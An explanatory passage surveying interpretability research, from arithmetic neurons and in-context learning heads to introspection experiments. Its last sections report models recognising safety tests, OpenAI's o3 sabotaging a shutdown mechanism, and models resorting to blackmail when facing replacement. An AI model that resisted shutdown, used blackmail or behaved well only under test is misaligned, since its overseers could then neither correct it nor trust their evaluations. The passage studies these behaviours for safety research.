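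These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Suppose a neuron's activity follows a cosine on the circle with period 10, peaking at 5. The table compares it with a neuron that follows a strict rule.

| Last digit of the sum | Cosine neuron | Strict "ends in 5" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | 0 |

Both neurons respond most to sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as a heuristic if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with those that fit the rule, so a cosine neuron could easily qualify. A cosine that repeats every 100 would look like a rule about a range of answers, or like Claude's rough estimate. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance with the real values.

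*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also reports regular waves in individual neurons. It finds 28 such neurons in one layer of a Llama model, which fall into groups according to how often their activity repeats. Setting them to zero greatly reduced accuracy on addition, but accuracy stayed high when they were the only neurons kept in that layer. The model used some of the same neurons for questions about hours, months and weekdays.

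The accounts conflict over how the last digits combine. If Claude has a separate entry for each pair of digits, removing the entry for 6 and 9 should spoil 36 + 59 but not 37 + 58, which has the same answer. In a pure Clock, both problems lead to the same point on the circle, so removing what represents that point should spoil both. The feature in Claude favours separate entries. However, training a transcoder to use few features at a time may cause it to break a smooth circle into separate pieces, and Claude and GPT-J may add differently. To decide between the accounts for one model, researchers would need to test both problems in this way on the model's own neurons.

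### Learning from examples in the prompt

Given "hot: cold, big: small, up:", a language model will usually continue with "down". It learns the task from the examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head as the basis of this ability.

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again, the head attends to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. Exact copying can't produce "down" in the example, since neither "up" nor "down" has appeared before. The argument therefore depends on looser matching, in which the head continues a pattern and not just a string of words.

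A function-vector head instead helps form a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the most influential heads attended strongly to the examples' answers, here "cold" and "small". Adding their combined output to a prompt without examples could make the model perform the task. Some, but not all, of these heads also behaved like induction heads when the researchers gave the model repeated random tokens.

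Disabling each kind of head to see which matters more can give misleading results, because some heads belong to both kinds. Suppose disabling 20 induction heads reduces accuracy by 12 percentage points, and five of those heads also carry function vectors. If disabling the other 15 reduces it by only one point, induction itself contributed little to the model's accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, made this kind of comparison in 12 language models, including Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They found that induction heads and function-vector heads are distinct, though correlated. Accuracy on tasks learned from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. This is strong evidence against the view that induction heads are mainly responsible for accuracy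 on such tasks.

Induction heads are still relevant. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads earlier in training, so a model may need the simpler mechanism to develop the other. The 2022 paper measured in-context learning partly by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. Copying names and phrases helps with that, even if it contributes little to working out that "up" should lead to "down". Some of the disagreement is therefore about which ability "in-context learning" refers to.

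Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to represent tasks separately from the words they apply to. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for "antonym" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym of "small" in English, French and Chinese. But their prompts named the task instead of giving examples, so this result isn't direct evidence about how a model learns a task from examples.

### A global workspace in a language model

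In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues claimed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to have found a structure that functionally resembles the workspace the Cogitate Consortium had looked for in people. In their account, a small part of the information in the model is available for reporting, reasoning and many other uses, while most processing happens outside it.

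To find this information, the researchers developed a method called the Jacobian lens. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, it measures how an activation affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it goes on to do so. The researchers call the set of these representations the J-space. It lies in a band of intermediate layers, according to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

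In an earlier study, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" without mentioning Texas. When they replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento", so it had used an intermediate step that it did not state.

If such steps take place in a workspace, the model should use a single representation of "Texas" for many purposes. Replacing it with "California" should change the capital the model gives, its answer to any other question about the state, and the state it reports using when asked. A rival account is that the model has several copies, one for reporting the state and others for reasoning about it. Replacing the copy used for reporting would then change the model's report but not the capital it gives.

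Gurnee and colleagues say that the model can report the contents of the J-space, hold a concept there on request, use it for silent steps in reasoning, and pass it on to many other computations. The ability to report the contents is the least informative of these, because the lens selects representations by their effect on what the model says. We would expect the model to have this ability under either account, so counting it in favour of a workspace would come close to the consistency fallacy. The lens doesn't select representations for their role in silent reasoning, so evidence that the model also uses them that way should count for more.

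Existing theories that predicted otherwise are harder to find. Supporters of integrated information theory, the main rival to global workspace theory in the human experiments, could accept that a computer program has a workspace and still deny that the computer is conscious. Global workspace theory is about the brain, and doesn't imply that language models have a workspace either. The finding therefore can't favour either theory over the other. It does bear on the narrower question of whether a language model keeps separate copies of a concept for separate uses.

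Workspace theory also influenced the search. In its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic says that Dehaene and Naccache's model inspired much of the work, and that it invited both to comment. They discussed the findings with one of the researchers in May and June 2026, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. These discussions probably improved the report, but they aren't the same as having supporters of a rival account agree beforehand on a result that would count against the workspace.

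Hugging Face's *J-Space* presents a small example of the lens on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences. Such an example can show that the lens works on that model, but testing for a workspace also requires comparing the J-space with the representations the lens leaves out. If researchers disturbed those representations as strongly as they disturbed the J-space, and silent reasoning declined just as much, the J-space would be a useful guide to what a model may say next, but there would be little reason to call it a workspace.

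## When does internal evidence add to what behaviour already shows?

Critics of neuroimaging also objected that even when a scan clearly favours one theory, psychologists could have learned the same thing by studying behaviour. Page, for instance, expected that any theory detailed enough to predict the results of a scan would also differ from its rivals in the behaviour it predicts.

A recording is plainly redundant when it repeats something researchers have already observed. If a volunteer presses a key with her left hand, a scan of her motor cortex may show which hand she used, but anyone watching her knows that already. For two theories A and B, a piece of behaviour *D* and a recording *R*, the combined likelihood ratio is

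P(*D*, *R* | A) / P(*D*, *R* | B) = [P(*D* | A) / P(*D* | B)] × [P(*R* | *D*, A) / P(*R* | *D*, B)].

The last term compares how probable the recording is under each theory, given how the person behaved. Suppose the behaviour favours theory A by 4 to 1. If the recording shows only which key the person pressed, the last term is 1 and the ratio stays at 4. If the recording is three times as probable under A even among people who behave the same way, the ratio rises to 12.

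Even then, critics argue, a better behavioural experiment might have separated the theories just as well. They are right whenever researchers can set up a situation in which the theories predict different behaviour. When researchers can't, they have to examine or alter the system's internal activity. Three disputes about language models differ in whether such a situation can be set up.

### Are a model's reports about itself made up?

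A language model asked what it is thinking about may answer "the ocean". This answer may depend on the model's internal state, or the model may have made it up, having learned from its training text how people describe their thoughts. Both accounts predict a fluent, plausible answer, and asking more questions won't show which is right, because researchers don't know what a true answer would be. Even a true answer may not show that the model examined its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because training taught it to say so.

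Lindsey therefore put concepts he chose into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 50 random words, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average for other words. The resulting list of numbers represents the concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the concept's numbers to the activations in one layer while the model read the question and answered. He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

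At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported an injection. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, but a report would still be more than six times as likely with an injection as without one. Lindsey chose the layer and strength after trying many, so 20% may be slightly too high. A denial is much weaker evidence that there was no injection, since the model missed most injections. After an injection of "ocean", one answer denied detecting an injected thought but went on to say that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

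Lindsey tested whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model didn't say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether an injection made the model likely to talk about the concept, with claiming to detect it being the easiest way to do so. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials.

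He also tested what models report about their intentions. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and wrote the model's answer himself, for instance "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting an unrelated word had a smaller effect, and injecting "bread" after the answer had no similar effect.

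The text of the conversation was the same each time, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations. Lindsey measured only behaviour here, but he needed access to the activations to set up a case where the two accounts predict different behaviour.

### What does the model detect?

These results are strong evidence that the reports are not pure invention, but they don't show what the reports depend on. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. They added trials that replaced the injection with a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept.

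The researchers used open models because outside researchers cannot access the activations of the Claude models that Lindsey tested. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced his basic result, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms. But both models also often reported an injection when only the prompt was odd. When asked to choose among a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". This favours the view that these models, at least, are sensitive to anything irregular.

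A model may name an injected concept correctly without recognising it, because injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread" in any context. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At its best layer for detection, their Qwen model reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model could partly read the injected concept, we would expect its wrong answers to be related to that concept.

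Injections also led Qwen to make other strange claims. In one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so this effect doesn't explain all of those reports, but it does inflate the raw detection rates.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a better result for Gemma-3-27B, a model that accepts images as well as text. In 34.7% of trials, Gemma named the injected concept without claiming to see it in the picture. It reported an injection in only 0.3% of 972 trials without one. Gemma also named injected concepts more often when the researchers asked about its thoughts than when they didn't. A simple push towards the word wouldn't explain this difference. None of the other models that followed the comparison prompt showed the difference.

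*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how Gemma-3-27B detects an injection. It describes "gate" features that make the model answer "no" by default, and features in earlier layers that respond to injections and suppress the gates. Naming the injected concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

The same paper tests whether some concepts merely happen to push the model towards "yes". The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between them, in both directions. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two opposite injections could be detected, but both were for 23.3% of the pairs. This is good evidence against that explanation. It doesn't count against Singh's, since a general detector of irregularities would need a circuit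 that responds to many different disturbances.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected a concept during one turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. Injecting concepts shifted the model's reports by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for random noise of the same size. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) objects that two changes of the same size can do different amounts of damage. If concepts disrupt a model more than noise does, a mechanism that detects only disruption would also respond more to concepts.

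Singh and colleagues think that even a perfect score would not show whether a system really monitors its own states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of its activations passed a threshold, and its reports might be identical to those of a system that does monitor itself. Research on animals had a similar difficulty. Some experiments suggested that animals know when they are uncertain, but other researchers explained the same behaviour without self-monitoring. According to Singh and colleagues, progress required neural evidence as well as behaviour.

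An experiment can also use internal data without needing them. Ji-An and colleagues computed labels from a model's own activations, gave it examples of sentences with these labels, and found that it could predict the labels of new sentences. They took this as evidence that the model could monitor its activations. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words as they entered the network, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. Most of the information in the labels was therefore already in the input.

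### Does a model behave well because it recognises a test?

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it does anything harmful in staged situations. A model that behaves well may do so everywhere, or only when it recognises a test. Both accounts predict good behaviour in tests the model recognises, but only the first predicts it in tests the model mistakes for real use. Researchers could therefore use behaviour to decide between the accounts if they could build such a test. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic tried this by observing the model in internal pilot use and in simulations that the company believed the model could not tell from real use, and that the results looked good.

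Researchers can't easily be sure that such a test has fooled a model, because the model may recognise the test without mentioning it. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report released with the model) that the model's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers may therefore need internal evidence just to find out whether their behavioural test is valid.

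Anthropic has discussed this problem, which it calls evaluation awareness, since at least the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. For several later models, it also tried to weaken their recognition of tests. Researchers compare activations on contrasting prompts to find directions that represent being tested, then reduce activations along those directions during a test. If the model behaves well only because it recognises tests, it should behave worse when this is done.

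The effects have mostly been small. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with deployers' harmful instructions. Other tests showed limited effects. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports more cooperation with misuse but little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with its recognition of tests weakened, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 normally did. In Opus 4.7, the effect on deception was slightly larger than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called it modest.

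Anthropic gave two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may help with misuse more readily in real use than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would also do this in real use. Weakening its recognition of tests would make it more likely to help with misuse in either case, so the result does little to favour one explanation over the other. Mowshowitz thinks the second should not be hard to test. Researchers could check, for example, whether the same representations become active when real users make harmful requests.

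Any change to a model's activations may also make it behave worse simply by disrupting it. To estimate this effect, researchers can push the activations equally far in unrelated directions. Suppose a model normally helps with 2% of harmful requests, but with 6% when researchers weaken the directions linked to recognising tests and 5% when they push the activations in random directions. Most of the increase would then be unrelated to recognising tests. Like a randomised-network control, this comparison can show that a finding is more than an artefact of the method, but not which explanation of it is right.

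Where the intervention had little effect, as with deception in Mythos Preview, the model may behave well for other reasons, or it may still have recognised the test. Mowshowitz reports that in Opus 4.6 the intervention made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. As with a doubtful bridging assumption, the less certain researchers are that they removed this recognition, the less unchanged behaviour counts against the idea that good behaviour depends on it.

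### Were models that resisted shutdown preserving themselves?

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Some models, particularly OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. They may have been preserving themselves, or they may have been unsure whether the shutdown or the maths problems took priority. These explanations predict different behaviour if a sentence or two in the prompt makes the priority clear.

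Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the experiment | How often the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| The model must allow a shutdown if it gets a warning | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
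| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

The 7% exaggerates the resistance, because the researchers counted any other action as a failure, even saving work or submitting answers early. The last two versions are the most informative, because if self-preservation explained the earlier failures, we would expect some resistance when the model faced being wiped, and some after it had finished its work. The model never resisted in 1,000 trials of each version, so the true rates are probably below 0.3%. o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three versions.

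Rajamanoharan and Nanda belong to an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, but they didn't need to examine any activations. They read the reasoning Gemini wrote before it acted. In the version with 84% compliance, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it had written that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. This suggested an explanation, which they tested by rewording the instructions, so they didn't have to assume that the written reasoning was accurate.

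Clearer wording hasn't always worked this well. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer wording reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but often didn't end it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the experiment and found it less effective than theirs. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Compliance depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Conflicting instructions explain this sensitivity better than a strong drive to survive does.

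Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models could still have a weak preference for survival but give more weight to clear instructions. In these experiments, such a preference would produce the same behaviour as no preference at all. Some readers of their post also objected that a model doesn't need a survival instinct to be dangerous, because shutdown interferes with almost any task and so gives a model that reasons well about its task a motive to resist. One reply was that this motive is much less worrying if a plain instruction can override it.

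In one Anthropic experiment, models had no explicit goal and faced replacement by a system with the same priorities, which removed the conflict of goals. Most of them still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion that the scenario wasn't real. Changing the scenario might help test the first two explanations, but no wording can guarantee that a model believes a fictional threat is real. To test the role of suspicion, researchers could weaken the model's representation of being tested and see whether it blackmails more or less often.
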